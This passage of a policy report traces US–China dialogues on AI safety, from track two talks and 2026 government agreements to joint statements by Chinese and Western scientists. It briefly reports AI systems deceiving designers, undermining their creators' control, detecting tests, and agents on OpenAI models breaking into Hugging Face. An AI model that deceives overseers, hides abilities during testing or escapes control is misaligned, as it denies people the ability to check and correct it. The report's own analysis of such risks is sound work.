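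English is a weak point in this defence. A worker who pretends to be a freelancer in another country has to write to employers, get through interviews and seem at ease with Western colleagues. After the 2006 contest, North Korean coaches thought their teams had needed more technical English. Syracuse taught technical English, and PUST's students spent four years with foreign teachers. North Korea may have found this much harder to supply for itself than lessons in algorithms. Outsiders cannot follow the students' careers, so they do not know how many later used their English for fraud. A cautious programme could teach in Korean or through interpreters, but its students would then find it harder to read foreign research or talk to the people who write it.

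### Could a safety norm travel this way?

Dublin Core shows that a technical norm can reach North Korea through an exchange. But the leader already wanted a library, the standard made it better, and nobody had to criticise a superior to adopt it. Any librarian could also check the result in the catalogue. A rule that developers must test a model and hold it back if it fails is much more demanding. Somebody has to report bad news about a project the leadership may have praised, and a foreign colleague would have no way of knowing whether anyone did.

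The conditions of contact make persuasion even harder. An official from a foreign ministry committee accompanied the North Korean researchers to Syracuse in 2003 and 2004 as interpreter and protocol officer. Seo and Thorson found that unplanned conversations, often over meals, mattered as much as the formal sessions, but a researcher who doubted official policy could hardly say so in front of a minder, or later in a fax sent through a diplomatic mission. The people who steal by computer are carrying out state policy, and their orders would not have changed even if a lecturer had convinced every student that the theft was wrong.

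Written standards may achieve more than conversation, because a government can copy a published standard without sending anyone abroad. In the early 2000s North Korea adopted legally binding definitions of AI terms that followed international ones, according to 38 North. Engineers might also accept methods for testing software, since a state wants its own systems to be reliable. The hospital network is a possible place to start, because Paragraph 11 exempts medical exchanges and doctors on both sides would want to know how often a diagnostic program is wrong. A foreign partner would first have to settle with its own government whether the exemption covers the software as well as the medicine.

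## The Brookings–Tsinghua talks and the official US–China agreements on AI

Chinese AI experts are far easier to meet than North Korean ones, and some advise ministries. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run an unofficial, or track two, dialogue on AI in national security. Over the same period, the American and Chinese governments started official talks on AI, let them lapse for two years and revived them in 2026. Some people involved in the unofficial talks believe those talks helped prepare for the official ones.

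### Who takes part

Members of both teams described the dialogue's history at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race by about 2018, while the two governments hardly spoke to each other about AI. He feared that each government would build up its military AI because it misread the other. The organisers began with only two countries because they thought nuclear norms had started between two countries and spread later.

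Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings proposed a US–China dialogue in July 2019, after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum. It approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, and the first round took place that October. The talks are privately funded, with money from the Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute, according to Brookings' spring 2024 commentary *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

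By January 2025 the teams had held 11 rounds of talks, meeting in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden. R. David Edelman, another member, had also served in government, and Jacquelyn Schneider designs war games at the Hoover Institution. The Chinese participants include Lu Chuanying, who studies cybersecurity, and Dong Ting, a security researcher at CISS. Xiao also draws on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, who hold their own meetings and contribute even when they do not attend the dialogue.

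Tsinghua's CISS has close government ties, as is common on the Chinese side of such talks. It does research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, according to its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Memos, definitions and war games

The teams published nothing about the dialogue for its first few years. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how it understood particular topics. Meserole thought the most useful memos described how AI systems can fail, because they showed that the other side understood the dangers. Meserole also said the memos helped participants argue against people who wanted to rush military AI into use, but gave no example of a decision that changed as a result.

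The participants soon found that they were using the same words differently, and they set up a working group on terminology. At the ninth round, in Munich on 18 February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They published a glossary that August. The teams compared definitions that each government's own agencies had published and did not try to write shared ones, although Forrest called the result a common glossary. Negotiators can use it to see where the two governments' definitions differ, but it commits neither government to anything new.

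Xiao was encouraged that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed on a glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2022, after ten years. Dong thought the differences were worth discussing. When the group discussed "meaningful human control", for example, members tried to work out how each country's security culture had shaped its understanding of the phrase.

Schneider introduced fictional scenarios to get people away from their prepared positions. The first were short written cases, and even these included the use of AI with nuclear weapons. Others dealt with disinformation and AI-enabled weapons that fired by accident. Schneider wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to stop an accident from turning into a war. The two teams took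 turns proposing scenarios, and the Chinese team's choices taught Schneider a good deal about what worried them. Lu remembered that almost everyone wanted to keep a human in the loop, because nobody knew how a crisis would unfold once AI systems were making decisions.

A separate track two series used a similar exercise. In the invented incident, an autonomous weapon hit a plane and killed a pilot from another country, and the weapon's owner said the algorithm had made a mistake. The participants realised that nobody would believe this explanation, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. They went on to draft standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents. A former senior American official said the exercise had shown the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough.

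By spring 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on a few principles. AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams still disagreed about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental tasks. The Chinese participants were more doubtful that anyone would build it soon, or at all. Dong attributed this partly to a Chinese philosophical tradition in which intelligence is endless learning from experience, and partly to Chinese companies' interest in practical applications.

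### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and the Los Angeles Times later reported that the Chinese side turned from runaway AI to export controls. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the official meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, because the delegations had arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they could achieve.

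Biden and Xi reached the first agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections or define control. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for the next year and a half, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

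### The agreements of 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to restart the talks. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan a few days later but gave no details of the agenda (South China Morning Post, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and that he expected talks within four to eight weeks.

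They took about four months. In July, sources told Reuters that the two sides would probably meet in September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls had not been on the AI agenda. Both remarks appear in The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. If Greer is right, the two governments avoided the subject that had dominated the Geneva meeting.

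China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Finance and trade officials had therefore taken over the subject. They meet often, which makes it easier to keep the talks going, but they are also bargaining over tariffs and chips.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Both lists include a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents, but they use different names for the technology, even though experts had spent years comparing definitions. The American list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", and says the two leaders agreed to use "super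 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), calls the technology AI throughout and does not mention any agreement on a new name.

The two lists also do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Under a separate promise, the two armed forces were to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups.

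In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries were setting up the channel and also expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and UA.News gives a similar account in *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Of the official plans so far, the exchange on testing is most clearly relevant to how companies make frontier models safe, since the Lima statement concerned only nuclear weapons and the channel would be used after something had gone wrong.

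Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described the agreement as covering "major" military operations. The first version would require a person to take part every time an air-defence system used AI to choose a target, while the second might only require a person to approve the start of a campaign.

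No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's quoted account mentions neither military decisions nor a promise by Trump. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions must stay with people. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target may have no real chance to refuse, even though the officer is "involved" in the decision.

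Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details and did not say when negotiations would start (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The leaders have another chance to explain the guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, which Trump has said Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Months earlier, sources had described the summit as a backdrop for a Trump–Xi meeting (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026).

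### Did the unofficial talks lead to the official ones?

The Lima statement is the best candidate for an official agreement that the talks influenced. In spring 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their view that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the two presidents endorsed the same principle that November. Kahl pointed out the connection at the event in January 2025. But the principle was already American policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had committed the US to keeping a human in the loop, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Chinese officials could have taken the idea directly from the US government.

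China's acceptance of the principle is therefore the part that needs explaining, and the dialogue may have helped bring it about. Chinese scholars who had discussed the question with Americans for several years could assure the foreign ministry that the pledge was not a trap. Xiao had an obvious reason to claim credit, but at the same event described the dialogue's results as mutual understanding and trust among the experts, and admitted that political tension had limited its progress. Forrest went much further and said that the nuclear pledge had come from the glossary. That is hard to believe, because the teams reached their understanding on nuclear weapons before they published the glossary, and none of its first six terms was specifically about nuclear weapons.

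The Geneva talks are weaker evidence, although MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare them. Just before the meeting, Brookings advised the two governments to discuss military AI and shared dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids. But the delegations arrived without an agreed agenda, so the dialogue had not settled what they would discuss.

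Unofficial talks more plausibly helped to put AI on the leaders' agenda. A participant in the series that met in Thailand told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 summit without track two dialogues, because officials first had to become comfortable with a complicated subject. Members of that group met Pentagon officials before the meeting in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The participant had first-hand knowledge of only the American side of this process, and could only hope that the Chinese members briefed their own government in the same way. Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, so even if the participant is right, the result cannot be attributed to any single dialogue.

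Some of the ideas in the 2026 agreements had appeared earlier in articles by Chinese scholars. On 12 May, just before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao suggested four narrow areas for cooperation: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel scenario exercises, discussion of terminology and risk frameworks, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. By November, Bessent had announced versions of the first and last. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had also called for incident reporting and exchanges on evaluation that May, and Bessent presented the notification mechanism as an American proposal. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, so the US and Chinese governments did not need a scholar to suggest one. The September documents also contain no wording distinctive enough to trace to the scholars.

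Few people seem to have moved between the unofficial and official talks. Kahl, Edelman and Fu Ying brought government experience to the dialogue, but Kahl and Edelman had left government before they spoke for it, and Fu Ying was already a former vice minister when it began. The officials named in accounts of the New York session were Bessent, Greer, He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, none of whom is known to be a member of the Brookings or Tsinghua team.

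Other events explain the timing better. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued while the governments were silent and after they started talking again, so it cannot by itself account for the change in May 2026. A newer factor was Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed both governments that spring. The leaders also planned several meetings in 2026 and needed results to announce, and a trade truce was due to expire in November. These pressures were strong enough to bring the governments together without any advice from scholars, but they do not explain why the two sides chose an incident channel over another measure.

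Edelman made a modest case for the dialogue in July 2026, saying that officials rarely have time for long studies and that a track two group can work out ideas that governments are free to adopt or disown. On the public evidence, the Brookings–Tsinghua talks probably gave both governments a better idea of what the other side would accept and some ready-made proposals, though the governments decided when to use them.

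### What former negotiators expect

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the British research institute GovAI, polled experts shortly before the September summit and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The experts were people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and people involved in current track two work on AI safety. Kimmel asked both groups to score 12 possible topics for official AI talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that talks between governments would lead to meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

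Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former negotiators gave only two topics a feasibility above 50 percent: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The track two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, the danger that models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. Kimmel thinks the last three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments want much the same thing.

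The gap between the groups is easy to overinterpret. People who join unofficial talks presumably believe in them already, while former negotiators remember the talks that collapsed. The groups may also have defined "meaningful progress" differently. A scientist might count a shared method for testing models, whereas a diplomat might count only a promise that both governments keep. Few people qualify for either group, so a handful of answers could shift an average.

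The scores are not probabilities either, so an average slightly above 3, the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale, does not correspond to any particular chance of success. Still, the feasibility question concerned official talks, which the former negotiators know from experience. Their pessimism deserves more weight there than on the value of a technical measure, where the track two group probably knows more. The September agreements do not show which group was right, because both governments had agreed to talk before and achieved little.

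### Channels that failed in use

Kimmel's caution comes from a long list of failures. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a telephone line that the two countries had set up for crises. The line worked, but the Chinese military chose not to connect the call. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way.

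Political quarrels have also halted talks on unrelated subjects. China suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. The NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese jet in 2001 caused similar breaks.

A third failure lay in the wording of a 2015 agreement, in which the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support computer theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. To show that the other side had broken the promise, a government would have had to prove the other's intent, and neither trusted the other's word on that. AI incidents raise the same difficulty. If an AI agent developed in one country breaks into a power company in the other, the victim has to decide whether the break-in was an accident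 or an attack. The first country's government could say through the new channel that it was an accident, but the exercise with the dead pilot suggests that the victim would not believe this without an agreed way to investigate.

Lu Chuanying is more hopeful about AI than about cybersecurity. In Lu's view, cyber diplomacy produced rules of responsible behaviour that nobody could check, and the governments ended up accusing each other of breaking them. AI safety is more technical, and neither country wants to lose control of its own systems. This holds for a model that behaves dangerously in a laboratory test, but less so for one that either country is using to spy on the other.

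In a broader reply to the sceptics, Edelman and Hass accept that the two governments do not trust each other but argue that talks can rest on mutual interest instead, as some talks between Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War. Meserole and Xiao both said that the dialogue had built trust, but they were speaking of a few dozen people who had shared dinners and war games, not of the governments.

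Mutual interest explains why both countries keep talking, but it is less reliable in a crisis, since both also had an interest in avoiding a clash in February 2023. Whether a government uses the channel depends largely on what it would have to admit. If Chinese police found a criminal group using a model to plan an attack on American hospitals, Beijing could pass on a warning at little risk to itself and would earn some credit for it. But if a Chinese company's own AI agent had broken into the hospitals' systems, the warning would amount to a confession, and officials might prefer to say nothing. The channel is therefore most likely to work for threats from third parties, which are also among the topics that Kimmel's experts rated highly.

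Even a willing government can only report what it knows. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no American federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed such laws. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. China's government has more power over its companies but divides that power among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the country's best specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

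## Joint statements by Chinese and Western AI scientists

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is mainly for security policy researchers. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), has brought together leading computer scientists since October 2023, including some who helped invent modern AI. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The 2024 meeting in Venice was the third of five so far. Each meeting has ended with a public statement signed by all four founders. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS.

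### Oxford and Beijing: red lines

The first group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and published its statement on 31 October 2023, just before the government summit at Bletchley Park. The 19 signatories warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of developers. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and called for red lines, with every copy of a model to be shut down at once if it crossed one. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full list of demands. The signatories did not say where the red lines should be, or how to shut down a model after thousands of people had downloaded its weights.

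Chinese and Western AI scientists named five red lines for AI in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence". No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

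Some of these lines are easier to test for than others. To test whether a model can copy itself, a developer can put it in a sealed-off network and tell it to try. There is no comparable test for an undue increase in power, because people first have to agree on what is undue. Enforcing the other lines depends on the one on deception, because test results can't be trusted if a model can hide an ability during testing.

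The Beijing signatories said developers should have to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their models would not cross a red line. They also proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on whether an international audit found its AI rules strict enough.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' announcement. The announcement is good evidence that the proposal reached people in government, but weaker evidence that they supported it, because hosts are usually polite about their guests' ideas.

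### Venice and Shanghai: proof and verification

In Venice that September, the scientists worked out what a developer's proof might look like. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. For example, if the red line is a model that can copy itself unaided, the threshold might be a model that manages half of the necessary steps. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design was safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. The signatories thought tests alone gave too rough a picture of a model to guarantee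 safety.

The signatories also wanted research into verification, so that a government could check such claims without trusting whoever made them. At first the methods would confirm a developer's test results. Later, one state might use them to check whether another had declared its large training runs. The signatories suggested independent audits, logging software, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

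New funds would pay for this research, but two versions of the statement differ on the size of those funds. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay for the magazine of the meeting's host, the Berggruen Institute, Gardels gives an eventual target of a third of AI research and development. The archived text has only "a significant fraction". If the vaguer wording is the later one, some signatories presumably thought a third was too much to ask.

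The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people and escape their control. Much of its statement repeated earlier ones, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The earlier statements had placed the danger mainly in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and called for an international body to help verify that models stayed within red lines. They also wanted more research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safety later.

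### London: from prohibition to controlled access

The fifth meeting was held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, the same spring that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. It dealt with a narrower subject, the use of AI by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The full statement is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of a state. They mentioned loss of control only at the end, as a future danger.

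In Beijing, the scientists had said that no AI system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. By the time they met in London, they accepted that the best models could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They asked developers to delay releasing such models, let trusted defenders use them first to repair the weaknesses, and check users' identities. They did not call for shutting down all copies, which the Oxford group had wanted. They also proposed that only vetted researchers have access to the most dangerous biological abilities. For models with open weights, where a developer cannot control access, they suggested removing hazardous biology from the training data, though they expected this only to slow the spread of such abilities.

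The London demands are a retreat from the red lines of 2024, but they are more practical and include steps a company or ministry could take at once, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They are also stricter in one respect, because the signatories wanted thresholds for testing and delayed release fixed in a "legal compact" instead of resting on voluntary promises alone.

The English and Chinese versions do not always match. The English text ends with a warning that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, whereas the Chinese text gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. That looks like a mistake, but the difference in how they define "non-state actors" could matter in practice. In English, the term includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while in Chinese it means actors without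 a government's authorisation. A private hacking firm under contract to an intelligence agency might fit the English definition but not the Chinese one, so two governments that wanted to exchange information about attackers would have to agree on which definition to use.

### The private meetings in Geneva

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The experts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. According to DailyAI's summary of the report, the Western companies' Chinese competitors ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part.

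The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation with experience of conflict diplomacy, arranged the talks. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024) lists misinformation, threats to social cohesion, technical cooperation and investment in safety research among the subjects discussed. One participant said that international standards for AI safety were impossible unless the people in the room agreed, and that others would follow if they did. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that the White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings beforehand.

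Nearly everything known about these meetings comes from the Financial Times' unnamed sources, and the participants published no statement. Outsiders cannot tell whether the talks changed what any of the three companies did. The participant's argument also depends on Chinese academics being able to persuade Chinese companies to go along.

### The Singapore Consensus

Companies from both countries have contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research problems in AI safety. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent people to the first exchange in April 2025, according to Euronews (2025). The resulting paper, published on 8 May, divides the problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Scientists can agree on such a list more easily than on a red line because the list doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything.

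A second exchange followed on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a revised list, came out in July. Its lead writers were Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. A steering committee of 14 oversaw the work, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in a personal capacity. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, supplied much of the secretariat.

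Five of the 14 committee members work at Chinese institutions. They include Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All four IDAIS founders are also on the committee, so the Singapore Consensus does not independently confirm the earlier IDAIS statements. Another member, Chris Meserole, helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and now works for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

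The list of contributors is more unusual because it includes staff from both Western companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) and Chinese ones (Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei). It includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, three of China's best-known model developers.

The revision, made a year later, adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because efforts to prevent misuse had fallen short. Research in this area includes faster ways to repair software and a shared system for reporting serious incidents. The revision also gives more attention to models with open weights, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It warns that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and that developers use AI to supervise other AI, so their own staff may struggle to understand how the supervision works.

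A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, which act on other computer systems instead of only producing text. The principles include giving an agent no more access than its task requires and ensuring people can interrupt it. The report draws on leading developers' accounts of their own methods. It is the part of the Singapore work closest to an exchange of safety practices between companies, although the developers chose what to disclose. The writers also conceded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, companies' incentives are at least as much of a problem as a lack of research.

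### Washington's proposal to the laboratories

Shortly before the official talks of September 2026, the American government floated the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, a source told Reuters (*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, The Korea Times). In July, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

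Such an arrangement could be useful if, for example, an American company banned a group that had used its model to attack hospitals. The group could switch to a Chinese model the same day unless the Chinese developer had received details of the group's accounts and methods. But those details would also show how the American company detects misuse, and a developer that publishes its weights could not block the group anyway. Trust between the companies is also low. In June the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and the US government wanted to raise distillation at the same talks.

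The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that the US government should draw on AI developers' expertise in its talks with China, while keeping their commercial interests in mind. That same week, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). China had proposed its own global AI organisation in 2025, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, so it has little apparent reason to join one led by the United States.

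Describing the New York talks in Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, Scott Bessent mentions an incident line between the governments but no channel between laboratories. A laboratory channel may still be under consideration, since the two sides had not yet defined how they would respond to particular threats.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, carried American proposals to Chinese counterparts. In July 2025, he had joined Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner, at a meeting in Shanghai with Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. At least one person has therefore worked with both the scientists and those preparing official talks, though nobody has shown that any of the scientists' demands were passed on.

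### Who signs, and who does not

Critics can point out that most signatories do not run AI companies, so they can recommend delaying a model but cannot delay one themselves. Nobody then working for a developer of large general-purpose models signed in Oxford. According to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, two such people signed at each of the next three meetings, out of between 24 and 32 signatories. In Beijing they were Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. In Venice they were Zhipu's chief scientist and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. Bowman signed again in Shanghai, as did a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. No one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek signed any of the four statements.

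Gardels, who defends the dialogues on behalf of a host, sees this distance as their strength. He argues that money and national rivalry have put AI in the hands of the least cautious people, and that only disinterested scientists with inside knowledge of the technology have the moral authority to correct that. The argument is persuasive when applied to someone like Hinton, who has no company to protect, but weaker for signatories who work for developers or for state-backed institutes that build models.

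A second complaint is that the people who attend already agree with each other. This is partly deliberate, as Guest and colleagues recommend. The organisers try to compensate by taking each statement to people outside the group. After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Hinton also met a vice-minister of science, although the official summary does not specify which dangers they discussed.

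The concern appears to have spread beyond the signatories. Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned at a Shanghai conference that July that AI able to improve itself could exceed human control. Concordia AI noted that Zheng had not spoken publicly on the subject before. Zheng did not sign the first four statements and may have come to this view by reading the same research as others in the field.

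The statements are also not binding. The signatories evidently see this as a problem, since in London they asked for laws. Gardels responds to this concern by citing Pugwash, crediting it with influence on the ABM Treaty and several other agreements. The evidence on missile defence supports a weaker claim, and it concerns private contacts rather than published statements.

### Traces in company policy and official texts

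Zhipu offers the best evidence that the red lines influenced a company. Its chief executive signed them in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu joined the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese frontier company to join, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But ByteDance did not join, even though its head of research had also signed the red lines. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had also approached Chinese companies directly. Zhipu's leaders may simply have been more willing than others to sign both.

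Anthropic seems to have influenced the scientists, rather than the reverse. The Venice signatories wrote that their thresholds built on voluntary company commitments such as responsible scaling policies, under which a developer adds safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic had published the first such policy a year earlier. No company is known to have adopted the scientists' most expensive demand, that it spend a third of its AI research budget on safety.

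In China, a laboratory did use the language of red lines. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a risk framework in July 2025 with red lines for self-replication, deception and several kinds of weapon. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, and Concordia's head, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement that same month. Even so, it is uncertain whether the statements influenced the laboratory or the reverse, because Zhou had proposed red lines and yellow warning lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice group adopted early-warning thresholds.

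Government texts are even harder to connect to the dialogues. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says the Oxford and Beijing statements informed official negotiations, but the passage does not name any. A Global AI Governance Action Plan released at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 proposed that countries recognise each other's safety tests, which resembles a Venice demand. A year later, the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called for AI to remain under human control and warned of threats to critical infrastructure, but both ideas were already widespread. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford group called for shutdown procedures, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humanity must be able to press a "stop button", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals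 on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Geneva participants had reportedly discussed proposals for UN debates, but it is not known whether any of the proposals reached the ambassador.

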